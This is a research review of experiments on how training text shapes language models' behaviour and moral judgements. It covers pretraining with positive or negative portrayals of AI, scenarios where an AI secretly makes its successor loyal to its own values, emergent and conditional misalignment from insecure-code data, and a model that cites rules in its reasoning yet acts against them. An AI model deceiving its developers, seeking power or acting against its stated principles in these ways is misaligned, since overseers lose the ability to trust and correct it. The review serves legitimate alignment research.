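The four models each had 6.9 billion weights. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining used another 50 billion. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, including any document that mentioned a robot or similar being alongside words such as "evil" or "kills". The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. The remaining two models trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

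The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published material on AI safety. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 scenarios, each of which had about 2,800 matching synthetic documents in the positive set and a similar number in the negative set. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads to new scenarios.

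| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Negative portrayals added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive portrayals added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on ordinary text chose it only slightly less often, and the negative documents raised the rate to chance, which is weak evidence that the model had come to prefer misbehaviour. The negative documents had no effect on the held-out scenarios. The positive documents produced a clear preference for the aligned action on both sets of scenarios.

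The filtering result suggests that ordinary discussion of AI makes a model more likely to choose the misaligned action. The filtered model's answers moved further from 50%, whereas ignorance of AI should move them closer to it. But the filter removed much besides hostile portrayals, including some articles on software, biology and the military. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each version, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between runs.

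### What survived post-training

All four models then received the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. When the prompt described the model as "helpful, honest, and harmless", the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, the filtered model 28% and the model with positive portrayals 9%.

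Post-training might have closed more of the gap if its safety examples had covered the same problems as the scenarios. The examples dealt mainly with people misusing a model, for instance to obtain dangerous information, whereas the scenarios are about an AI deceiving people or seeking power.

Surprisingly, the model trained on negative portrayals chose the misaligned action only 21% of the time after post-training, well below the rate for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They also trained models with the synthetic documents added only late in training, and got different results. The table shows misaligned choices on the scenarios with matching documents. The post-training figures were measured with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt.

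| When the model met the synthetic documents | Negative, before post-training | Negative, after | Positive, before | Positive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 34% | 45% | 34% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 51% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| During midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 6% | 14% |
| In a final 1% of training | 74% | 43% | 1% | 9% |

Negative documents added late in training did make the models worse, and the damage persisted. They also affected the held-out scenarios, where the rate before post-training rose from 40% to 60% or 68%, depending on the timing. So negative portrayals can affect those scenarios, even though they had no effect there in the main experiment. Waight and colleagues' warning about Chinese state media also applies here, since they too trained their models on the slanted text last.

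In the model trained with negative documents throughout, the rate of misaligned choices fell sharply near the start of midtraining. Nobody has a good explanation for this drop, which happened without any change in the share of negative documents in the training text.

Adding positive portrayals only during midtraining gave about four fifths of the benefit of adding them throughout training, with a tenth as much synthetic text. It gave only about half the benefit when the prompt left out the "helpful, honest, and harmless" description. The rates were then 35% for ordinary text, 24% for midtraining alone and 13% for the full treatment. Adding the portrayals in the final 1% of training worked better than midtraining with either prompt. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on such documents instead of paying for a new one.

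The effect also survived further training on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. But it offered no protection against harmful data, and all four models became broadly misaligned when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

### Did the models learn a valence?

The positive and negative synthetic documents differ in what the AI does as well as in how favourably they describe it, so these results don't show that favourable wording alone produces well-behaved AI. Under the writing instructions, each document had to explain what the AI did, why it did it and why it rejected the alternative. In one positive document, an AI finds a security flaw in another system's code and reports it, even though the report will trigger an audit. In the matching negative documents, the AI stays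 silent. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the strict test of carry-over, which would need the same report to be called "admirable" in one version and "officious" in the other.

In the test, the model was also told that it was an AI and asked, "What do you do?" With a subject such as a water tariff, a model would not be asked to answer as the thing described. A model could learn to associate AI systems with honesty and behave honestly when told it is one, without any change in its moral judgements. The persona account predicts this, because the documents describe the character that the model later plays.

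A check on the scenarios supports this interpretation. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to choose as a misaligned AI would. It could evidently tell the two actions apart in either role, so its score depended on the role it was given. The same may be true of the smaller models. Questions about other AI systems, such as whether one that concealed a flaw had acted wrongly, would come closer to measuring a model's moral judgement.

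Tice and colleagues also tried a more general kind of favourable portrayal. They added kind AI characters to out-of-copyright fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, and used about 880 million tokens of these stories in midtraining. The stories worked far less well than the documents about specific decisions. This suggests that a pleasant association with AI is not enough, but the evidence is modest because fiction spends many words on plot and scenery, and the AI characters face few of the dilemmas in the test.

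### Positive and negative documents with similar effects

If a model learned a general valence for AI, positive and negative documents should push its behaviour in opposite directions across many kinds of test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) provides evidence on this. The researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of either the positive or the negative documents. A third copy received neither. All three then had post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which could have masked or amplified the effect.

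On the original scenarios, the three models came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. On seven conversation tests, however, which covered matters such as deceiving users and following OpenAI's published rules, the model trained on positive documents and the one trained on negative documents scored about the same in five. The positive model did better on a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, but worse on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult cases. Both matched or beat the untreated model on all seven tests. The three models did not differ significantly on average when they had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating.

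OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. This might also explain why the model trained on negative portrayals throughout pretraining ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, but it fits less well with the finding that models trained on those portrayals late ended up worse. Whether a portrayal is positive or negative seems to matter in situations close to the ones described, and much less in others. This pattern suggests that the models learned how AIs act in particular dilemmas, rather than forming a single good or bad association that affects everything they do as an AI.

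The researchers tested only one set of documents at one stage of training, and they warn that the documents may have made models better at recognising a safety test without improving how they behave elsewhere.

### When later training disagrees

In ordinary training, post-training may contradict what a model learned earlier. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, such as giving priority to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Others trained on documents about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 assignments in which both principles favoured the same crew.

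The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights. When the principles later conflicted, the version trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while a version trained on unrelated text followed it 37% of the time. This confirms that descriptions in midtraining can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter required. The model trained on charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time. Increasing the charter documents from 190 million tokens to a billion raised this only to 17%. The profit-seeking model was more resistant. When a similar 2% of its assignments favoured the charter, it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained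 on unrelated text. So a little contrary evidence can remove most of the effect of midtraining, but not always all of it.

This weakens any general claim that portrayals learned early will persist. Tice and colleagues found that they persisted after post-training that mostly did not address the behaviour in question, and a few hundred examples of an AI acting deceptively might have changed the outcome. But nothing else in the training text supported the invented charter. Real attitudes to AI, or to councils that raise water charges, appear in many documents of many kinds, which might make them harder to override. Baines and colleagues did not test this, and they trained most versions only once.

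Their experiments also show that describing actual decisions makes a large difference. About half the charter documents worked through a particular case, and the rest discussed the rules in general terms. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture followed the charter 65% of the time, compared with 37% for one trained on the general discussion alone and 22% for one trained on unrelated text. If the same holds for the portrayals of AI, much of their effect came from the decisions they described.

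A model's actions can also differ from what it says. The two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the contrary 2%, were about equally accurate about the charter's rules and about equally likely to say they would put rules before profit, but their assignments differed. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. A test that measures only verdicts could therefore suggest that an early influence has survived when it no longer governs what the model does.

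### Helpfulness training and concern for animals

Post-training can unintentionally erode a stance the model learned earlier in training. Seawell and colleagues started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as brainstorming and summarising, and another on 5,000 coding examples. The original model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions from the ANIMA benchmark. The score fell to 35.7% after helpfulness training. After coding training it was 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the original score.

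One question came from a farmer considering culling wild horses. The model trained for helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, and gave a cost per animal for shooting from the air. The model trained on coding also called culling potentially the most effective option, but it raised ethical concerns and suggested fertility control and rehoming. Answers score higher on ANIMA when they mention the animals' interests, so a model's score can fall because its answers become narrowly practical, even if its view of culling has not changed.

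After helpfulness training, scores also fell on questions that were not about animals. Scores on ANIMA's control questions dropped from 56% to 22%, which Seawell and colleagues accept may indicate a general loss of ability. On English questions about other moral problems, the helpfulness model scored 46.4%, compared with 58.0% for the original and 71.9% for the coding model. The study did not give the same helpfulness training to a model that had not been trained on the compassion documents, so it is unclear how much of the lost concern came from those documents and how much Llama already had.

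When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, both kinds of prompts lowered the score on the same questions. It fell from the original 60.2% to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and to 30.3% with coding prompts. The two runs used different systems to reward answers, so the subject of the prompts may not explain the gap between their scores.

Some effects of the same kind of midtraining do seem to last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that training on documents about animal welfare, which never mentioned humans, also made models more compassionate towards people than a comparison model trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after further instruction training. A more compassionate persona would explain this greater concern for people, but a positive association with animals alone would not.

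## Emotional wording at the moment of judgement

In the training experiments, researchers changed a model's training text and then questioned the model, usually in neutral words. Other researchers leave the weights unchanged and put emotional or loaded words in the question. Their results show how models use the associations they already have, but not how a particular set of articles changed a model. One of these studies traces a framing through a model's layers to its answer.

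### Feelings added to everyday dilemmas

Saim and Jiang collected 4,678 short descriptions of acts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They chose acts that tend to divide opinion. For each one, GPT-5.1 picked a fitting positive and negative emotion from a list of twelve, then wrote one version with each emotion by adding a phrase such as "Feeling joy". Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

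A second dataset has groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The same emotion was added to all four claims in a group. A reversal means that the emotion changed which pair, the reasonable or the unreasonable, the model rated higher on average.

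| Model | Shift with a positive emotion | Shift with a negative emotion | Reversals, positive | Reversals, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

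The ratings given by the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed least. Positive emotions raised every model's ratings except Gemini's, and negative emotions lowered the ratings of five of the seven models.

Some reversals would probably have happened if a model had rated the same claims again without any change in wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this noise with 2,939 longer posts from the same forum. When four models judged an unchanged post more than once, their verdicts changed on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but reversal rates of 3% or 4% could easily be noise, while the 20% rate in Llama 3.1 8B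 is much less likely to be.

Saim and Jiang also report that an emotion narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 18% to 58% of groups. Random variation would narrow a gap about as often as it widened one, so these rates are weak evidence of an effect.

The instructions may have enlarged the shifts. The models received all three versions of an act together, with an instruction to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". This could have led them to treat the emotion as something that should matter, much as participants in the early conditioning studies may have guessed what the experimenter wanted. A stricter test would present each version in a separate conversation, without that instruction.

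For comparison, four people rated all three versions of 100 acts. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original acts, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, so negative emotions did not make them harsher. Saim and Jiang conclude that people's judgements don't shift systematically as the models' do. Four annotators are too few for such a general claim, and the studies of disgust in people needed far larger samples to settle a similar question. One annotator also rated acts 0.85 points higher when a negative emotion was added. Without that person, the average rise is only about 0.04.

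### When the agent's feeling is relevant

In the disgust experiments, the person making the judgement felt the emotion, whereas in Saim and Jiang's sentences the person who acted feels it. The actor's emotion can be a good reason to change a verdict. Shouting at a child out of fear, because she has run into the road, is different from shouting at her out of anger. One of the templates, "Out of" followed by an emotion, states a motive outright. A feeling can also hint at facts the sentence leaves out. Relief suggests the narrator had expected trouble, and remorse suggests the narrator knows of some harm.

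Remorse is the clearest exception to the general pattern because, although it is a negative emotion, it tended to make the models rate an act as more acceptable. In a separate set of acts on which most people agree, it raised Qwen3-30B's ratings by 1.79 points, and all four human annotators reacted in the same direction. Relief, although positive, often lowered the models' ratings. A model that had learned only that unpleasant words go with condemnation would show neither effect. When Saim and Jiang left out these two emotions, the effect of negative emotions on Qwen3-30B changed from +0.15 to −0.38. The models therefore seem to react both to whether an emotion is positive or negative and to what it suggests about the person.

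Even so, many of the emotions should make little difference to the judgement. Most people who buy a puppy feel joy, so mentioning the joy is almost no evidence of whether it was right to use a breeder. An average over thousands of acts mixes cases like this with cases where the feeling matters, so it can't show how often a model made a mistake.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. The emotional versions described suffering with vivid details such as "terrified screams". Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points across the three kinds of change that the researchers tested. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the emotional details raised the share who would break the rule by 10.5 points. Each person saw only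 one version of a dilemma, so nobody could compare the wordings.

Emotional descriptions can therefore affect people's judgements too. These shifts may be reasonable in both people and models, because worse suffering is a stronger reason to help. But the models did not always shift on the same dilemmas as people. Among six models that Sauter and Schirmer compared with the survey, the correlation between the model's shifts and people's shifts ranged from −0.12 to 0.61.

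The adjectives in the tariff articles differ from both kinds of emotional wording. "The library's wretched new fee" expresses the speaker's opinion without describing the library's motives or anyone's suffering. The closer comparisons are therefore with studies that vary who is speaking or which side's vocabulary the question uses.

### Source labels and political terms

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as vaccination policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, one with no source and nine with different named sources, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no source, average agreement was mostly above 90%. All four models agreed less when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from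 China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, 6.18 percentage points overall and 24.43 points on politics and international relations.

DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% from "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese speaker would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 gave an argument for public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA".

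Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judged each statement from the viewpoint they associated with its supposed author. They add that post-training could have taught the models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects. A simple negative association with China explains the results less well, because DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person. The effect looks more like the persona route, except that the persona is that of the supposed author.

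In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed only the political vocabulary of policy questions. One version of a question might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. On average, the choice of terms moved a model's stance by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side that uses those terms. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

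Closed models differed considerably. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did so in at most 0.9%.

The paired terms are not exact synonyms, since "illegal" means that someone broke the law. The choice of term is also evidence about the person asking. When the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative, the eight models in that part of the study gave answers between 0.61 and 1.48 points apart. A model could similarly infer the user's politics from "illegal immigrants" and adjust its answer to match. It could also infer something about a user who calls a fee "wretched" and adjust its answer accordingly.

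Models do not always side with the user. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often made the verdict on the narrator harsher.

### From a framing to an answer inside the model

All of these experiments compare models' answers without examining how the models produce them. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz looked inside a model in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They studied Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, both straight after pretraining and after *instruction tuning*, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. They wrote 100 dilemmas based on the fantasy series *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma had sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether the actions were justified.

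Each of the model's 34 layers produces a *hidden state* for every token, a list of 2,560 numbers that the next layer takes as input. Konrad and colleagues examined the hidden state of the last token before the answer.

They began with a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. They trained it to distinguish sympathetic from condemning versions of some dilemmas, then tested it on others. High accuracy means that the hidden state contains information about the framing, but not that the model uses this information to answer.

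Next they calculated two directions, each of which is also a list of 2,560 numbers. The *framing direction* is the average hidden state for the sympathetic versions minus the average for the condemning ones:

d_framing = mean(h_sympathetic) − mean(h_condemning).

The *judgement direction* comes from the model's last step, which gives every possible next token a score called a *logit* and then converts the logits into probabilities. The model has a set of weights for calculating the logit of "Yes" and another for "No". Subtracting one from the other gives

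d_judgement = w_Yes − w_No,

which is the direction in which a hidden state has to move for "Yes" to gain on "No".

The cosine of the angle between the two directions shows how far a change of framing also moves the hidden state towards an answer. If the framing moves it by 10 units, a cosine of 0.31 means it moves 3.1 units towards "Yes", while a cosine of 0.04 means only 0.4 units. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

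| Measurement in Gemma-3-4B | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of the probe | 92% | 97% |
| Cosine between the two directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Average change in the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, from condemning to sympathetic | 0.04 | 12.18 |

The framing was almost as easy to read from the hidden state before instruction tuning as after it, but only the tuned model's answers depended on it. Before tuning, the change was 0.04 logits, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 1.04 and is not distinguishable from no effect here. After tuning, the average change was 12.18 logits, which multiplies the odds by almost 200,000. A few very large shifts raised that average, but the median of 6.83 still multiplies the odds by more than 900. In the tuned model, the condemning versions produced a firm "No" on average,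 and the sympathetic versions left the two answers about equally likely.

Two directions can line up without one affecting the other, so the researchers also intervened in the tuned model with *activation patching*. They ran it on a condemning version, replaced the last token's hidden state at layer 20 with the one from the sympathetic version, and let the remaining layers finish. The share of the gap that this recovered is

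R = (score after patching − condemning score) / (sympathetic score − condemning score),

where the score is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. The average R was 0.52. With the average scores of about −12 for condemning versions and 0 for sympathetic ones, an R of 0.52 would raise the score from −12 to about −5.8. Patching in the other direction recovered 0.89 of the gap, perhaps because the model leaned towards "No" anyway. The score for the abstract versions was about −8.

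Much of the effect passes through a few *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. When Konrad and colleagues replaced the output of ten selected heads with its average over all the dilemmas, the gap between framings fell from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads hardly changed the gap. They conclude that instruction tuning connected a representation of framing the model already had to its answer.

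### Reasons for caution about the Gemma result

The base model's result may reflect the format of the question more than the model's judgement. A model trained only to continue text may not treat "Yes" and "No" as answers. If so, neither framing nor anything else would change them much. Base models do give evaluations in a more suitable format. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave seven base models unfinished sentences such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", and the models favoured the better of two acts. Brazilek and Dunn also changed the preferences of base models by fine-tuning them on short passages. Konrad and colleagues could repeat their test with unfinished sentences, or with a few answered examples in the prompt.

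The framings also change much more than the tone. In one dilemma, a man is about to destroy most of the world's population. He narrates the sympathetic version and says that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people. A refugee boy who dies in the attack narrates the condemning version and does not know about the agreement. In another dilemma, a servant called Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his courage, while the condemning version blames the family who used him and left him there, so the question of whether "these actions" were justified refers to different people's actions in each version. A human reader could reasonably answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other.

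In a control with ten dilemmas, the researchers held length, style and emotional vocabulary constant across framings, and the average shift was still 10.78 logits. This suggests that the facts and the narrator, rather than the emotional words, account for most of the effect, though ten dilemmas is a small sample.

The models may also have read a great deal about these series. Replacing the names in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas reduced the average shift from 8.96 to 6.19, so recognising the story may explain part, but not all, of the effect.

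Konrad and colleagues found a positive shift in all ten instruction-tuned models they tested, ranging from 3.60 logits in Llama 3.1 8B to 17.75 in Qwen2.5-32B. Only Gemma-3-4B had a matching base model, so the claim about what instruction tuning changes depends on one pair of models. Larger models were not consistently steadier, although Saim and Jiang's results might have suggested they would be. Within the Qwen family, the shift was 7.89 logits in the smallest model and 17.75 in the largest, but logit shifts may not be comparable across models of different sizes.

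*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that, in three instruction-tuned models, the direction for a style of moral reasoning was almost independent of the direction for approval or disapproval. Konrad and colleagues' two directions did overlap, and the difference probably comes from the texts. In the *Rule vs. Consequence* dataset, each style of reasoning appears with both approving and disapproving judgements, so a contrast between styles should largely cancel the judgement out. A contrast between sympathetic and condemning stories can't do this, because sympathy already favours one answer. Some overlap in Konrad and colleagues' results is therefore unsurprising, and how much it grew after tuning is more informative.

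### Moral content or cue words

A direction or component that changes a moral answer might respond to the moral content of a case, to anything good or bad, or just to a word such as "morally" in the prompt. Liga and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned.

The researchers used 227 pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few tokens, such as "comforting" or "mocking" a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, while others differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, as when a guest greets or avoids the host of a party. A third group is about things, such as a harvest after good or bad weather. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs. The researchers ended each phrase with either "is morally" or just "is", and compared the probabilities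 of words such as "right" and "wrong" coming next.

An earlier test on a separate set of phrases had identified ten attention heads in each model with a strong influence on moral answers. These heads were just as involved in other kinds of judgement. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, averaged 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. On 400 independently written scenarios, removing the heads' output reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

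Adding a single direction to the hidden state could also shift every kind of judgement. Liga and colleagues calculated this direction from the pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and adding it made the models rate moral acts more favourably too.

They got a very different result for *features*, which are patterns that a separately trained program finds by breaking a hidden state down into a few parts from a large learned set. They examined features that had seemed to distinguish moral from neutral phrases, and most were responding to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. These features were 70% to 99% as active for phrases about things, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as for phrases about moral acts. Without "morally", they were nearly inactive. A researcher who had tested only moral prompts could easily have concluded that the features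 detected moral content. The features captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so the models may represent moral content in ways that this method misses.

The models can identify which kind of standard applies. When completing "is a matter of", each of the 14 chose the same category as the annotators for 81% to 92% of the phrases. In seven of eight smaller models, removing the information that marks a case as moral weakened the moral preference by 2% to 11%. Most of the judgement seems to come from parts of the model that are also used to judge manners and taste.

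This would give a learned dislike a plausible way to affect moral judgements. If training on hostile articles made a tariff seem bad in some general way, the same parts of the model could make it seem unfair. But Konrad and colleagues' results suggest that this effect may not extend to every kind of evaluation. They tested positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather, and at layer 25 the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.02 with the judgement direction, compared with 0.31 for the moral dilemmas. When they added the moral question, the cosine was −0.01, but asking whether the actions were justified makes little sense for a description of the weather, so this control is weaker than it looks. Liga and colleagues tested only short phrases and did not use the models' chat format. Neither study tested whether an evaluation learned in training, and absent from the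 prompt, affects moral judgements in the same way.

### What fixed weights cannot show

When a loaded word changes a model's answer, the model may have learned the association from pretraining text. Alternatively, it may have learned from human raters during post-training to respond sympathetically to distress or to agree with users, or it may be making a sensible inference about the case. An experiment that varies only the prompt can't separate these explanations. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results and suggest comparing successive versions of a model from the same training process.

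One such comparison, by Konrad and colleagues, links the change to instruction tuning as a whole but does not show which examples or rewards caused it. The probe worked on the base model, which shows that the model had already learned to distinguish the framings during pretraining, but any model that understands the stories should be able to do that.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds each. They then measured 32 biases known from human psychology, including framing effects. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning data. This is compatible with the Gemma result if pretraining creates a tendency and later training affects how strongly it appears.

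But OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size and design as well as training text, so even this experiment can't show that the text caused the biases. Pretraining the same model on different texts would be a cleaner test, but Itzhak and colleagues considered it too costly. Tice and colleagues have since done this for portrayals of AI, but none of these studies has done it for emotional wording.

The test would take less compute with fine-tuning. A researcher could ask the two copies of the model trained on the tariff articles the same neutral question about the tariff, and measure how far apart their hidden states are along the judgement direction.

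## Ways to reduce carry-over

A developer who wants a model to learn the tariff's prices but not the reporters' opinion of it can edit the articles, explain their slant during training, restrict how training changes the weights, or test the model afterwards. Few experiments have tried these remedies on emotional wording alone. Most experiments try to prevent *emergent misalignment*, a much larger side effect in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without warning of them. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. A remedy that works on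 an effect this large may not work on a change of tone, so much of the evidence below is indirect.

### Changing the training text

The most direct remedy is to delete the loaded words. If a developer cuts "wretched" from "The council's wretched tariff charges £2 per cubic metre above ten", the model no longer has to learn to predict that word. The food safety experiment by Graham and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to help. After training on accurate answers in a plain voice, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to correct dangerous beliefs than after training on accurate answers in a wellness voice. But Claude wrote both versions from scratch in a single reply, so the experiment does not show how well a developer could neutralise existing slanted text.

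Neutral rewriting also preserves a writer's explicit opinions and choice of facts. When Claude rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's tone but kept their arguments, the political shift shrank on one measure and grew on others. The effort depends on the stage of training. Rewriting a hundred articles takes minutes, but rewriting a pretraining corpus would require a model to generate about as much text as the new model is trained on, and each rewrite might lose or distort a fact.

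A developer could instead keep both sets of articles, so that every price and date appears once with praise and once with disapproval. This assumes that opposite framings cancel out. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model learned both habits, answering in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.

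A formula from Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, shows how the same thing could happen with opinions. They write the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over the personas p that the model might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

Suppose a supporter of the tariff calls it fair 90% of the time, an opponent 10% and a neutral reporter 50%. If balanced training leads the model to answer as the supporter 45% of the time, as the opponent 45% and as the reporter 10%, it will call the tariff fair in 0.405 + 0.045 + 0.05 = 50% of its answers. This average matches the neutral reporter's rate and hides the fact that nine in ten users received a partisan's answer.

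Balance is also hard to define. The balanced economics answers still moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right, and Graham and colleagues conclude that the answers carried right-leaning implications relative to the model's starting point. However, those answers took a middle position rather than pairing opposite ones. The two sets of tariff articles would make it easy to test paired framings directly.

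### Mixing in ordinary data

Graham and colleagues also retrained their economics models with an equal amount of ordinary helpful-assistant data mixed in. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and remained significantly to the left of the original in all ten subjects outside economics. The right-leaning model remained significantly shifted in only two of the ten. The assistant data may have leaned slightly left, as language models' own answers often do, which would offset a shift to the right but not one to the left. Nobody has tested this explanation. Mixing in generic data is easy to do, since the data is easy to obtain and the developer does not need to identify the unwanted slant.

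A model that seems to be fixed may still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

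The pattern was stronger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations in the training data. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1%. They then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resembles the coding tasks. With this instruction, after training on only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

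Training on good data afterwards worked better. When GPT-4o was trained on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations after the insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction. This was about ten times the rate without the instruction, but still very low.

In the tariff example, a model trained with generic data mixed in might answer neutrally when a user asks whether the charge is fair, but condemn the charge when a user asks for help with a local news story. Developers who use this method should therefore test the model on both kinds of request.

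### Stating why the text is slanted

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for security flaws for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The models learned to write the same flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. Supplying a flaw to a teacher who asked for it doesn't imply malice the way hiding one from a customer does.

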